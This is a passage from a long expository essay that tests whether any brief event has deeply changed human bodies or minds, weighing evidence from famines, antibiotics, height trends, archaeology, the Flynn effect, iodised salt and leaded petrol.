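Genes can also change by chance, especially in a small population. In 2023 Wangjie Hu and colleagues proposed that the ancestors of modern humans fell to about 1,280 breeding individuals around 930,000 years ago and stayed near that number for well over 100,000 years. They suggested that a new human species arose at about the same time. Critics argue that the statistical method produced a false sign of a crash, and other methods of inferring population history from living people's genomes do not clearly show one.

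An earlier paper, *Divergence, demography and gene loss along the human lineage*, estimated that the breeding population fell from about 100,000 to 10,000 at around that date, some 980,000 years ago. The estimate doesn't show how fast the population fell, because the model assumed a sudden drop and solved only for its date.

Even if the severe version is true, the crash would not have changed human bodies quickly. In a population of 1,280 breeders, chance typically shifts the frequency of a gene variant at 50 percent by about one percentage point per generation. The population loses 1/2,560 of its genetic diversity each generation, so losing half takes about 1,800 generations, or more than 50,000 years. A crash may kill most of a population within a decade, but the survivors have the same kinds of bodies as those who died, and their descendants change slowly.

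### A century of growing taller

Milk can affect both growth within a lifetime and genetic change over many generations. *Dairying and the evolution and consequences of lactase persistence in humans* (Stock and Wells, 2023) reports that drinking milk, which supplies extra calories and protein, seems to go with greater growth, both in the past and today. A child who still makes lactase can use those calories at once, but the genetic variant that lets adults do so took thousands of years to spread.

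Increased height is the best-documented developmental change. The NCD Risk Factor Collaboration, an international network of health researchers, pooled measurements of more than 18 million people to estimate the adult height of people born between 1896 and 1996 in 200 countries. South Korean women gained the most, about 20 centimetres, and Iranian men gained about 16. Americans, who were among the world's tallest people at the start, gained much less, and their height then levelled off.

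South Korean women's gain of 20 centimetres in a century is about 6 centimetres in thirty years, or roughly one standard deviation of women's height. At that rate, an average woman would have been taller than about five in six women born a generation earlier. The genetic score that changed fastest, the one for light skin, shifted by 0.005 standard deviations in the same length of time. If anything, this comparison overstates the genetic change, because a polygenic score captures only part of the variation in a trait.

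The usual explanation for the gain in height is better food and fewer childhood infections, so the gain lasts only as long as those conditions do. In parts of sub-Saharan Africa, people born in the 1990s were shorter as adults than those born a generation earlier. The change is also probably not fundamental, since a body 6 centimetres taller works in much the same way, although taller people tend to have less heart disease and somewhat more cancer.

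The economic historian Robert Fogel and the economist Dora Costa argue that control over food, disease and working conditions has changed the human body over the last three centuries without genetic change. They call this "technophysio evolution". They estimate that since 1800 average body size has grown by more than half and average lifespan has more than doubled. They think that better-fed mothers and children develop healthier organs, which wear out later. Part of their evidence comes from the medical records of Union veterans of the American Civil War, who in old age had much more chronic disease than later generations of American men.

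If Fogel and Costa are right, the change was deep but too slow to contradict premise 2. A doubling of lifespan spread evenly over two hundred years is an increase of about 11 percent per generation. The doubling also overstates how much bodies have changed. Much of the early gain came from saving infants, which raises average lifespan without changing how adults age.

### The Dutch famine

Researchers have used the Dutch famine of 1944–45 to study developmental changes with a sudden cause. German forces blocked food supplies to the western Netherlands in the autumn of 1944, and official rations in the cities fell below 1,000 calories a day, at times to about half that. Food returned with the liberation in May 1945. The shortage began and ended abruptly, and Dutch doctors kept good birth records, so researchers can tell which months of a pregnancy fell within it. They can also compare people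 who were in the womb during the famine with siblings who were not.

Babies whose mothers starved late in pregnancy weighed about 300 grams less at birth. Hunger early in pregnancy often left birth weight normal, but the children had higher rates of obesity as adults and, in some studies, of heart disease. Six decades after the hunger, which lasted about half a year, researchers found small differences in the chemical marks that help switch genes on and off, although the genes themselves were the same.

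The famine was not a turning point for human bodies because it had lasting effects on so few people. Adults in the same cities lost weight and mostly regained it, and children conceived after the liberation developed normally. Among people exposed before birth, the lasting effects were mostly changes in risk. Many of them stayed healthy, and any difference is visible only when groups are compared.

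A wider famine would have the same difficulty. Conditions in a given year affect the growth only of people who are still growing, and most people are adults. Even a permanent improvement takes time to affect most of a population. If a population stays the same size and everyone lives to 80, only 37.5 percent of people will have been born since the improvement began thirty years earlier. Unless a population is unusually young, a change that acts mainly before birth or in early childhood cannot reach most people within one generation. The same applies to iodine and lead, which act on growing brains.

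### Infection before and after antibiotics

Medicines are not bound by that limit, because they work on adults too. American death rates make it possible to check Newitz's claim that penicillin made no difference in the long term:

| Year | Deaths from infectious disease per 100,000 Americans |
|---|---|
| 1900 | About 800 |
| 1937 | About 280 |
| 1952 | About 75 |
| 1980 | About 36 |
| 1995 | About 63 |

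Sulfa drugs, the first effective drugs against common bacterial infections, came into use in the mid-1930s, and penicillin reached American civilians in 1945. By 1937, the death rate had already fallen by nearly two thirds, mostly because of cleaner water and milk, better food and housing, and vaccines. That gradual decline supports premise 1.

The decline sped up over the next fifteen years. The rate had been falling by about 2.8 percent a year, apart from a spike in the influenza pandemic of 1918. At that pace it would have reached about 183 deaths per 100,000 by 1952, but it fell to 75. The difference of 108 is a rough estimate of the new drugs' effect, and somewhat too high, since other improvements may have sped up as well. It is only about 15 percent of the total decline between 1900 and 1952. Still, the risk of dying from an infection fell by almost three quarters nationwide in those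 fifteen years.

Judging by these figures, Newitz's conclusion about the long term is wrong. The rise after 1980 came largely from AIDS, a viral disease that antibiotics cannot treat, and even at the peak of that rise the rate was less than a quarter of its 1937 level. Resistant bacteria are a serious problem and could still undo some of the gain.

Whether antibiotics count as a turning point depends on what "deep" means. The definition used for the four tests is a change in how bodies or minds work, and antibiotics don't meet it. Penicillin kills bacteria or stops them from multiplying, but the patient's immune system stays the same. Without the drug, the patient is about as vulnerable as someone in 1900 with the same general health. A critic could fairly answer that surviving pneumonia is a larger change in a person's physical life than gaining 6 centimetres, and that a definition that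 excludes it makes premise 2 too hard to refute.

### How the candidates score

| Case | Brief | Population-wide | Deep | Lasting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black Death, effect on genes | Yes, about four years | Doubtful | Doubtful, at most a small shift in immunity | Probably not |
| Lactase persistence | No, at least 150 generations | Yes, in northern Europe | Yes | Yes |
| Crash 900,000 years ago | No, over 100,000 years | Yes, if it happened | Unknown | Unknown |
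| Other selection in the last 10,000 years | No | Varies, often a minority | In some cases, mainly immunity | Often, but some reversed |
| Adult height since 1896 | Partly, up to 6 cm a generation | Yes, in many countries, over a century | Partly | While good conditions last |
| Technophysio evolution | No, two to three centuries | Yes, in rich countries | Yes | So far |
| Dutch famine, before birth | Yes, about half a year | No | Partly, mostly changes in risk | Yes, for life |
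| Antibiotics | Yes, about fifteen years | Yes, in the United States | No, unless survival counts | While the drugs work |

No case passes all four tests. Antibiotics come closest, failing only on depth. The Dutch famine was brief and had lasting effects, but it fails on reach. Height and technophysio evolution affected whole populations but took too long, although at South Korea's pace one generation was enough for a visible change. Of the genetic cases, lactase persistence fails only on brevity, because it took thousands of years.

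Premise 2 therefore holds on this evidence, but the reasons it holds limit what we can predict from it. Genes and growth change a population slowly because new people have to be born and grow up. Antibiotics avoided this wait by acting on people already alive, and the brain–computer interfaces that Kurzweil expects would do the same.

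## Claimed revolutions of the human mind before modern records

Scholars have proposed several periods when human minds may have changed. Four well-known proposals are about 50,000 years ago, roughly 1300 to 700 BC, 800 to 200 BC, and the European Middle Ages. No psychological tests exist from those times, so the evidence consists of tools, ornaments, texts and differences between people alive today.

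### Behavioural modernity

People with skeletons much like ours lived in Africa long before anyone painted the caves of Europe. Archaeologists use the term "behavioural modernity" for habits that recent hunter-gatherers share but the earliest humans seem to have lacked, such as making art, ornaments and tools of standard shapes. The archaeologist Richard Klein has argued for decades that these habits arrived late and quickly. In *Anatomy, Behavior, and Modern Human Origins* (1995), he wrote that the first anatomically modern Africans left much the same archaeological remains as the Neanderthals, and that a major difference developed only 50,000 to 40,000 years ago. The oldest indisputable ornaments and the first routine use of bone, ivory and shell for standardised objects date from then.

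In *The Dawn of Human Culture* (2002), Klein and the science writer Blake Edgar suggest that a genetic change in Africa about 50,000 years ago produced the fully modern brain, and that people with this brain then spread into Eurasia and replaced or absorbed the Neanderthals. They admit that the evidence for a genetic change is circumstantial. Fossils don't show when speech began, so Klein hoped that geneticists would find and date the genes behind language. Stanford Magazine's *Red All Over* reported in 2002 that German researchers had apparently helped his case by comparing the human version of a language-related gene, now known as *FOXP2*, with the chimpanzee and mouse versions. But geneticists later found the human variant in Neanderthal DNA too, as American Scientist's *Refuting a Myth About Human Origins* explains, so it is probably hundreds of thousands of years old.

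The main archaeological objection came from Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks, who argued in *The revolution that wasn't* (2000) that the revolution was largely an illusion, created by archaeologists who knew Europe's record much better than Africa's. Modern humans reached Europe with their habits already formed, so the change looks abrupt there. In Africa, they found many of the same behaviours tens of thousands of years earlier, including long-distance trade, fishing, bone tools and the use of pigment. These behaviours appeared at sites far apart in space and time rather than together. Later finds have strengthened their case. People at Blombos Cave in South Africa engraved crosshatched lines on pieces of ochre about 75,000 years ago, and people in Morocco made shell beads about 140,000 years ago.

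Klein replies that a few scattered objects don't establish a habit. In a passage from 2000, reproduced in an MIT OpenCourseWare handout, he asks that any claim of art older than 50,000 years rest on fairly large numbers of clearly patterned objects from deep, undisturbed deposits. This is a reasonable precaution against reading meaning into accidental scratches, but it also favours his conclusion, because less survives from older sites.

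Scerri and Will (2023), in *The revolution that still isn't*, reviewed the African evidence and partly disagreed with both sides. They found no date at which a complete modern "package" appeared, but also no steady accumulation across the continent. Innovations appeared in different regions at different times, and some lasted for a while and then disappeared. Scerri and Will infer that people had similar mental abilities throughout, and that population size and contact between groups strongly influenced which behaviours they developed and kept. A large, well-connected population is more likely to preserve a skill, which can die out if only a few people know it. The older story of a sudden revolution still has a wide audience and, as the podcast Many Minds points out, appears in influential books by Jared Diamond and Yuval Harari.

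A late mutation also fits poorly with the abilities of people today. Geneticists estimate that the ancestors of the San of southern Africa began to separate from those of most other people well over 100,000 years ago. The San have the same capacity for language and art as everyone else, so if the crucial mutation arose 50,000 years ago, it must have reached them later through intermarriage. *Culture, genes, and the human revolution* examines whether genetic changes caused cultural innovation or followed from it, which remains uncertain. Genetic change did follow cultural change in the case of milk, since Europeans kept dairy animals for thousands of years before most of them could digest lactose.

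Even if Klein is right, his revolution was not a turning point by the four tests, because a useful gene variant takes thousands of years to spread. It is sudden by the standards of archaeology, in which ten thousand years is a short time.

### Jaynes and the voices of the gods

In *The Origin of Consciousness in the Breakdown of the Bicameral Mind* (1976), the psychologist Julian Jaynes proposed a much later change. He argued that the builders of the first civilisations lacked consciousness, by which he meant introspection, the ability to observe one's own thoughts. He believed people learn this ability through language. In his account, when these early people faced a difficult decision, they heard a hallucinated voice, took it for a god's and obeyed. He called their minds "bicameral", meaning two-chambered, because one part gave orders and the other followed them.

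According to a 1977 review by the philosopher Ned Block, Jaynes thought people first became conscious in Mesopotamia around 1300 BC, and in Greece and Palestine some 600 years later. Jaynes also thought the Incas were still not conscious when the Spanish conquered them in the sixteenth century, and his main evidence, by Block's account, was how easily they lost.

For Greece, Jaynes relied mainly on Homer. *They Were Noble Automatons Who Knew Not What They Did* (Moore, 2021) notes that he placed the change between the composition of the *Iliad* and that of the *Odyssey*. *The disunity of the self* (2021) summarises his view that the heroes of the *Iliad* never introspect, reminisce or make up their own minds, and that the poem has no single word for "mind" or "consciousness". Introspective passages begin to appear in the *Odyssey*. Jaynes saw a similar contrast in the Old Testament between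 Amos, who reports what God tells him, and the much later Ecclesiastes, whose author reflects on his own life.

The texts don't fit this reading very well. Block points out that Patroclus disguises himself as Achilles to frighten the Trojans, and that Joseph's brothers dip his coat in goat's blood to deceive their father. Both deceptions require a plan and some idea of what others will believe. The vocabulary is also richer than Jaynes's argument suggests. *‘Minds’ in ‘Homer’* (Dedović, 2021) counts eight words in the two poems that a translator might render as mind, heart or spirit. One is *noos*. In the first book of the *Iliad*, Achilles' mother asks him not to hide his grief in his *noos*, which suggests that he has a private inner life. Jaynes held that such words originally referred to the body and its sensations, and that some of the awkward passages were later additions. That may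 be true of some lines, but his theory is hard to test if its supporters can set aside the lines that contradict it.

Block's deeper objection is that Jaynes confused the way people thought with their theory of how they thought. Someone who credits a god with his idea has still had the idea. Songs about aching hearts are not evidence that people today think with their hearts. Literary conventions can change within a generation without any change in how the minds of writers and readers work.

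Jaynes answered in a 1990 afterword that for some things the concept and the thing are inseparable. Nobody could have played baseball before there was a concept of baseball, and he thought the same was true of introspective consciousness. This argument reasonably supports the claim that people had to learn to introspect in a particular way, but it gives little support to the claim that the people who planned Babylon were automata. Block himself allows the weaker claim, suggesting that people who believed the gods moved them may have been less introspective, and that Freud's ideas have made us more introspective in some respects than our grandparents.

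Diuk, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2012), in *A quantitative philology of introspection*, tried to measure the change by calculating how close in meaning the words of a text are to the word "introspection". The score rose over the course of the Bible, but in Greek and Roman literature it rose and fell with the fortunes of those societies. In twentieth-century writing, they found that introspective topics became steadily more common except for abrupt drops before and during the two world wars. People could still introspect in those years but were writing about other things, and the same could be true of the poet of the *Iliad*, whose subject was also a war.

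### The Axial Age

The German philosopher Karl Jaspers noticed that Confucius, the Buddha, the Hebrew prophets and the Greek philosophers all lived within a few centuries of one another. In the late 1940s he named the period from 800 to 200 BC the Axial Age, because he saw it as the axis of history. In five regions (China, India, Iran, Israel-Palestine and Greece), people supposedly began to question myth and authority, and to judge rulers and themselves by universal moral standards. Later scholars described the change as the start of "second-order thinking", or thinking about thought. Some psychologists attribute it to affluence, which they argue let elites take a longer view of life and so made self-discipline more attractive.

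Jaspers's Axial Age lasted 600 years by his own dates, or about twenty generations, which is too long to count as a sudden event. Others have placed its boundaries anywhere from 1400 BC to AD 650. But the claim that separate civilisations changed their way of thinking at about the same time is remarkable enough to be worth checking.

Mullins, Hoyer and colleagues (2018), in *A Systematic Assessment of "Axial Age" Proposals Using Global Comparative Historical Evidence*, tested the idea of an Axial Age with Seshat, a database that records facts about past societies in a standard form. They chose twelve traits that writers on the Axial Age regard as typical of it, including moral norms backed by religion, rulers who do not claim to be gods, limits on those rulers' power, and laws that apply to everyone. They studied Jaspers's five regions and five others (Egypt, Turkey, Italy, Cambodia and Japan).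 For each century from the third millennium BC to the second millennium AD, they scored each region from 0 to 12 by counting the traits present. They consulted specialists on each region and considered popular religion as well as the beliefs of philosophers and courts.

Many of the traits were centuries older than the Axial Age, and some were thousands of years older. Egypt and Turkey had several of them long before 800 BC, and in Turkey the Hittites of the second millennium BC may already have regarded their kings as mortal. All of Jaspers's five regions except Greece had fairly strong moral ideologies before his period began. Cambodia acquired many of the traits in the first millennium AD, before Buddhism became its main religion, so an imported Axial creed doesn't readily explain them. Scores could also fall, as in Italy, where rulers became more autocratic as the country became Christian.

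Jaspers was partly right, since all five of his regions showed important traits in the later first millennium BC, and rulers in several places became more constrained at about that time. Abrutyn (2021), in *Reconceptualizing the Axial Age as the Re-emergence of Transcendence*, acknowledges serious disputes about what happened and why, but considers it undeniable that these societies went through cultural revolutions. Mullins and colleagues would partly agree, since what they dispute is the idea of a single age confined to a few places.

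The scores from Mullins and colleagues can't show whether minds changed. The researchers concede that they could not measure ways of thinking directly, so they coded the institutions and doctrines that new ways of thinking were supposed to have produced. A law code that binds the king, for example, is evidence about politics. People could write one without thinking in a new way, and those whose thinking had changed might lack the power to impose one.

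### The medieval Church and the family

The fourth proposal has the best data. *The Church, intensive kinship, and global psychological variation* (Schulz, Bahrami-Rad and colleagues, 2019) argues that the Catholic Church changed European psychology by changing the family. Before the Church intervened, most Europeans, like people in many other farming societies, lived among clans and often married their cousins. From late antiquity the Church banned marriage between more and more kinds of relatives, and early in the second millennium it extended the ban to sixth cousins. It also forbade polygamy and legal adoption and encouraged couples to set up their own households. By 1500, and in some places centuries earlier, most people in western Europe lived in small families with weak ties to wider kin.

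According to the theory, children adapt psychologically to the social world they grow up in. A child in a clan learns to obey elders and be loyal to relatives, while a child in a small, mobile household has to learn to deal with strangers. Schulz and colleagues therefore expected that people whose ancestors spent longer under the Western Church would now be more individualistic, less conformist and more trusting of strangers.

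They dated the Church's arrival in each part of Europe by the spread of bishoprics between 550 and 1500, and adjusted each country's total for migration after 1500. They compared these totals with 24 measures of psychology and behaviour, including:

- whether people group a rabbit with a dog (same category) or with a carrot (which it eats), a test of analytical thinking that covers 31 countries;
- how often people give blood without pay, in 169 countries;
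- how many New York parking tickets diplomats from 149 countries left unpaid while they had immunity.

*Mapping the end of incest and dawn of individualism* (2019) reports that diplomats from countries with more cousin marriage were more likely to get a ticket and less likely to pay it.

Across countries, the correlation between years under the Western Church and an overall scale of individualistic, impersonal psychology was 0.63, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. After controlling for geography, 500 more years under the Church were associated with a difference of 0.80 to 1.15 standard deviations in four of the measures, including attachment to tradition and trust in outsiders relative to one's own group. There was no such relationship for years under the Eastern Orthodox Church, which enforced much weaker rules on cousin marriage. The pattern also appeared between regions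 of the same European country, and among adult children of immigrants living in the same country whose parents came from different places.

Stephen Stich, a philosopher who was not involved, said that if the claim is even roughly right "it couldn't be bigger", according to Harvard University's *Media coverage for "The church, intensive kinship, and global psychological variation"* (2019). The evidence that the Church's marriage rules caused the psychological differences is much weaker than the evidence that the two are correlated. Schulz and colleagues acknowledge that without a decisive natural experiment they cannot prove that the rules changed anyone's psychology. Critics add that many of the tests of whether kinship links the rules to psychology had low statistical power. They also suggest that communities already becoming more individualistic for other reasons may have accepted the rules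 most readily. The comparison of immigrants' children is the best reply to people who attribute the differences to present-day laws and wealth, because those children grew up under the same government, but it cannot rule out other things that parents pass on, such as schooling or attitudes with a different origin.

The theory also describes a slow change. If the effect built up evenly, 0.80 to 1.15 standard deviations over 500 years is about 0.05 to 0.07 per thirty-year generation, too little for any parent to have noticed in their children. These figures are differences between national averages, so they can't be compared directly with the gains in individual height.

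But the even pace is an assumption, because all 24 measures come from people in recent times. The same correlations could have arisen if psychology changed within a generation of a bishop's arrival, or if it hardly changed until people from small families moved to industrial cities.

### Why fast and slow changes can look alike

Minds don't fossilize, so in all four cases scholars have had to infer them from other evidence. The inference is especially weak when it rests on a lack of evidence. Stibbard-Hawkes (2025), in *Reconsidering the link between past material culture and cognition*, examined the belongings of three present-day African forager groups. These foragers have minds as modern as anyone's, but they own few things, mostly made of materials that rot. An archaeologist would find very little sign of symbolic thought in their abandoned camps and, by Klein's standard, might conclude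 that they had none.

Patchy survival can also make an old habit look like a sudden invention. Suppose people wore beads at every period, but only 5 percent of sites preserve any. If archaeologists have dug ten sites older than 50,000 years, the chance that none contains a bead is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. If they have dug a hundred younger sites, the chance of finding beads in at least one is over 99 percent. Beads would then seem to arrive 50,000 years ago, even though people had always worn them. McBrearty and Brooks complained of a similar problem, because archaeologists had dug far more in Europe, which modern humans reached late, than in Africa.

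Dating errors, by contrast, can make a fast change look gradual. Radiocarbon dating reaches back only about 50,000 years, which is about when Klein places his revolution. Methods that reach further are often uncertain by 5 percent or more, which is at least 3,500 years for an object 70,000 years old. Even if everyone in Africa had started using beads in the same year, a standard error of 3,000 years in each site's date would scatter the dates of the first beads over about 12,000 years. American Scientist's *Human History Written in Stone and Blood* describes how such uncertainties long frustrated attempts to compare the timing of innovations in different parts of Africa. Written records reduce the uncertainty but don't eliminate it. Seshat's coders recorded one value per century, so a reform that took ten years and one that took ninety can produce the same entry.

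The evidence against these four revolutions is stronger than the evidence against sudden mental change in general. It goes against a single genetic change 50,000 years ago, an unconscious Homeric Greece and a unified Axial Age, and the Church's influence, if real, probably took centuries. But some 1,700 generations have lived since Klein's date, and for nearly all of them the record is too coarse to reveal a change that took only thirty years. A sceptic who says that no brief event has ever transformed human minds therefore can't count them as 1,700 observations in favour of premise 2.

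## Measured changes in human minds since 1900

Psychologists began giving standard tests to large numbers of people early in the twentieth century. Their records cover only about four generations, but in far more detail than beads or poems do, so a change in minds that took thirty years or less should be visible in them.

### Learning to read

In 1931 and 1932, the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria visited villages in Uzbekistan and Kirghizia, where the government was setting up collective farms and teaching adults to read. He wanted to know whether this changed how people reasoned. In one task, he showed villagers pictures of a hammer, a saw, a hatchet and a log, and asked which three belonged together. People with some schooling chose the three tools, while illiterate peasants tended to insist that all four belonged together because a saw is useless without wood. By Luria's count, 21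 of 26 illiterate peasants sorted objects only by practical use, and all 12 young people with a year or two of schooling sorted them by category.

Luria also told villagers that all bears in the far north are white and that Novaya Zemlya is in the far north, then asked what colour the bears there are. Many answered that they had never been there and could not say. He concluded that schooling and collective work had given people a new, more abstract way of thinking.

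Luria's evidence for this is weak. The groups were small, and the people who had gone to school were younger and may have differed in other ways. A villager questioned by an official-looking stranger during forced collectivisation also had good reason not to vouch for things he had not seen. Some peasants, when pressed, said that going by Luria's words the bears must be white, so they could draw the inference but did not accept it as an answer. In 2005 Dias, Roazzi and Harris reported that unschooled adults in Brazil reasoned better from strange premises when the story was set on another planet. Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole had earlier studied the Vai of Liberia, some of whom learn a local script at home without going to school. Literacy without schooling made little difference to their reasoning on such tasks, while schooling made more. Much of what Luria measured was probably practice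 in answering school questions.

Brain scans provide firmer evidence that reading changes people. In 2010 Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues compared 63 adults in Portugal and Brazil, of whom 10 were illiterate, 22 had learned to read as adults and 31 as children. In readers, a patch of the left visual cortex called the visual word form area responded strongly to text. According to the summary in *Mirror-Image Equivalence and Interhemispheric Mirror-Image Reversal*, readers also had stronger early responses in the visual cortex, written sentences activated their whole left-hemisphere language circuit, and one of their speech areas responded more strongly to speech sounds. Most of these differences also appeared in people who had learned late. The word area responded less to faces in readers, which led Dehaene's team to speculate that literacy might make people worse at perceiving faces.

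Dehaene-Lambertz, Monzalvo and Dehaene (*The emergence of the visual word form*, 2018) scanned the brains of ten six-year-olds six or seven times before and during their first year of school. Responses specific to words emerged within months, while responses to faces stayed largely stable, so the worry that learning to read weakens responses to faces may be unfounded. Adults can change almost as fast. Skeide, Kumar and colleagues (*Learning to read alters cortico-subcortical cross-talk in the visual system of illiterates*, 2017) taught illiterate adults in India to read for six months and found altered connections between the visual cortex and deeper parts of the brain.

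These changes seem to affect the connections between brain cells more than the number of cells. *Why did humans surpass all other primates?* describes a study that found more grey matter in several brain areas in people who learned to read as adults than in illiterate people, but notes that extra connections could explain this. The paper's own neuron counts in part of the hippocampus, a region important for memory, showed no difference between men with little schooling and men with eight years or more.

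Learning to read can therefore change a person's brain in months, but literacy has taken more than a century to spread through most of the world's population. About one adult in five could read in 1900, and nearly nine in ten can now. Some places changed much faster. According to official Soviet figures, literacy in Uzbekistan among people aged 9 to 49 rose from about 12 percent in 1926 to 79 percent in 1939. Officials were under pressure to report success, and many of the newly literate probably read poorly. Still, the campaign did not have to wait for a new generation, because adults could learn too. If the figures are even roughly right, a measurable brain change reached most of a population in thirteen years.

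### The Flynn effect

An IQ test compares a person with others who took the same test. Its makers set the average at 100 and the standard deviation at 15 points. When they retested populations with old tests, average scores kept rising. This rise is called the Flynn effect after James Flynn, the political scientist who documented it in the 1980s.

*One Century of Global IQ Gains* (Pietschnig and Voracek, 2015) combined 271 samples with almost 4 million participants from 31 countries. Between 1909 and 2013, scores on full IQ test batteries rose by an average of 0.28 points a year, or 8.4 points in thirty years. Fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems such as finding the next number in a series, rose by 0.41 points a year. Crystallised intelligence, which includes vocabulary and general knowledge, rose by 0.21. Gains were faster between the world wars, at about 0.72 points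 a year, enough to add nearly a full standard deviation in two decades, though the data from that period are thinner.

Taken literally, these gains imply that the average person of 1909 would score about 71 by the standards of 2013, close to the usual threshold for intellectual disability. Nobody believes that half of the adults in 1909 could barely manage their own affairs. Flynn argued that people had become used to abstract categories and hypothetical questions, and he cited the peasants Luria studied as people who had not. He thought minds had changed more in what they were practised at than in their basic capacity.

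Others put more weight on test-taking skills, such as working fast and guessing when unsure. Pietschnig and Voracek note that substantial gains remain in studies that correct for such changes. They also found larger gains on tests less closely related to *g*, the general ability that psychologists infer because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. This suggests that the rise is not simply a rise in general intelligence. *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?* repeats a warning that higher scores on standard tests don't mean that younger people are smarter in practice. Researchers who disagree have pointed to younger chess champions and growing numbers of patents, but better training and more scientists could explain those.

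In several countries, the rise has since stopped or reversed. Norway's evidence is especially useful because its army tested most young men for decades. Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2019), in *Norwegian IQ scores are falling*, report that average scores began to decline with men born after 1975. Some researchers had suggested a genetic cause, with lower-scoring people having more children. If this were the whole explanation, there would be no decline among brothers, since they have the same parents.

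*Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* (2018), by the economists Bratsberg and Rogeberg, compared the test scores of brothers born between 1962 and 1991. Later-born brothers tend to score slightly lower anyway, as Marginal Revolution's *Is the reversal of the Flynn Effect environmental?* (2018) mentions, so the comparison has to allow for birth order. The rise, turning point and decline in scores all appeared within families. This rules out a changing mix of parents, including through immigration, as the main cause, but the paper does not establish which part of the environment was responsible.

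Some of the measured change may come from the tests themselves. *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries*, a 2026 review, reports that Norwegian conscripts' arithmetic and vocabulary scores fell sharply from the mid-1990s, and that researchers have blamed digital calculators and outdated word lists. A more recent Norwegian study in the review attributes the changes in scores mainly to shifts in how the test works and in what people specialise in. An average can also hide opposite changes. Conversable Economist (2019) relays a suggestion that large losses at the most abstract level of reasoning may accompany gains at the level below.

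### Iodised salt

The Flynn effect had many causes that worked together slowly. Iodised salt is harder to reconcile with premise 2 because it was a single cause that arrived very quickly and raised mental capacity without anyone having to learn anything.

The thyroid gland needs iodine to make hormones that a growing brain depends on. If a pregnant woman gets too little iodine, her child may suffer permanent mental impairment. Parts of the United States, including the area around the Great Lakes, have little iodine in their soil and water, and many people there used to have goitre, a swelling of the thyroid. Salt companies began adding iodine to table salt in 1924, and within a few years much of the country was eating iodized salt.

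Feyrer, Politi and Weil (2017), in *The Cognitive Effects of Micronutrient Deficiency*, estimated the effect from army records of the two world wars. Doctors who examined recruits in the First World War had recorded goitre, which shows where iodine was scarce. The recruits of the Second World War included men born just before and just after 1924. The economists used the branch each man entered in place of his test score, because the army steered men who did well on its aptitude test towards the Air Forces. If iodine mattered, men born just after 1924 should have been more likely to join the Air Forces than men born just before, and the difference should have been larger in goitre districts.

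It was larger, and the economists translated it into a gain of about 15 IQ points, or one standard deviation, for the most deficient quarter of the population. If nobody else gained, the national average rose by just under 4 points, roughly as much as the Flynn effect adds in a decade. The estimate is indirect, and other improvements in goitre districts at the same time, such as better schools, could have inflated it. Still, 15 points is not far above the difference of 7 to 13 points that most reviews find between children from deficient and well-supplied areas.

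The gain went to children who were in the womb or very young after 1924, because adults' brains had already formed. Some older people were harmed, because a thyroid that has long lacked iodine can become dangerously overactive when the supply returns. Deaths from thyroid disease rose sharply after iodized salt went on sale.

By 1954, thirty years later, about half of all Americans were under 30. If a quarter of them came from the most deficient places, the people who had gained the full 15 points made up about an eighth of the population, so iodised salt fails the population-wide test nationally. Within the goitre districts, the share would have been close to half, and the gain was large and permanent for each person who received it. A sceptic's defence of premise 2 in those districts therefore depends on a rather narrow margin.

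The sceptic has a better reply about how deeply iodine changed minds, since it gave children in Michigan the kind of mind that children in iodine-rich districts already had. The exception is extreme deficiency, which in the Swiss Alps had caused cretinism, a profound mental disability that often includes deafness. Switzerland began to iodise salt in 1922, and doctors have found no new cases among people born there after about 1930. Iodised salt made a difference in kind for people who would otherwise have had cretinism, but they had always been a small minority.

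### Leaded petrol

Lead also affects growing brains, but it lowers IQ. Oil companies added it to petrol from 1923 to make engines run more smoothly, and children breathed it in exhaust fumes. McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, estimate that Americans had lost 824 million IQ points to lead by 2015, an average of 2.6 per person. The estimated loss was greatest for people born between 1966 and 1970, at an average of 5.9 points.

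The researchers estimated these losses rather than measuring them directly. For 1976 to 2016, they took blood lead levels from national health surveys of 11,616 young children. For 1940 to 1975, when no such surveys existed, they estimated blood lead from sales of leaded petrol, using the relationship between the two from 1976 to 1993. They sorted each year's children into seven bands by blood lead, assigned each band an IQ loss taken from earlier studies of children, and multiplied that loss by the number of people.

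The estimate therefore depends heavily on the earlier studies. *Lead exposure from general aviation emissions in the UK* cites one that found a loss of 7.4 IQ points as blood lead rose from 0 to 10 micrograms per decilitre, but only 2.5 more between 10 and 30. Small exposures seem to cause most of the loss, and their effects are the hardest to separate from those of poverty and poor housing. Claire Ernhart, a former member of the team whose figures McFarland and colleagues used, objected that most of the team's measures of exposure showed no significant effect at low levels. The team replied in *Lead and IQ in Children* (Lanphear, Hornung and colleagues, 2006) that it had decided in advance to focus on the measure most strongly associated with IQ, which was blood lead at the time of the test. This rule avoids many separate comparisons, but choosing the strongest association can exaggerate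 the effect.

McFarland and colleagues may have underestimated children's exposure to lead. They estimate that about 7 percent of children born between 1966 and 1975 had blood lead above 30 micrograms per decilitre. *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* reports that screening programmes between 1972 and 1975 found 11 percent of children above 40, although these programmes may have concentrated on the worst-affected districts.

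A loss of 5.9 points cancels about 21 years of the Flynn effect at its average rate. It would also have mattered most at the extremes. If everyone in a population loses 5.9 points, the share scoring below 70 rises from 2.3 to 5.4 percent. Hardly anyone noticed at the time because other influences were pushing scores up. People who say that no event has altered human minds in living memory are relying partly on their impressions of the past, which would have missed this loss.

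The recovery took about one generation. Nearly all American children born between 1976 and 1980 had blood lead above 5 micrograms per deciliter, compared with 6 percent of those born between 2001 and 2005. But most people who were exposed as children are still alive, so the average for the whole population is changing much more slowly than the average for children.

### Smartphones and adolescents

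The psychologists Jean Twenge, in *iGen* (2017), and Jonathan Haidt, in *The Anxious Generation* (2024), claim that something close to a turning point happened recently. Haidt says a "great rewiring of childhood" took place from 2010 to 2015, when teenagers moved their social lives onto smartphones. Smartphone ownership and depression among American teenagers did rise at roughly the same time. The share with a smartphone rose from 23 percent in 2011 to 95 percent in 2018. In the main government survey, the share who had a major depressive episode in the past year rose from 8 percent in 2010 to almost 16 percent in 2019 and about 20 percent in 2021.

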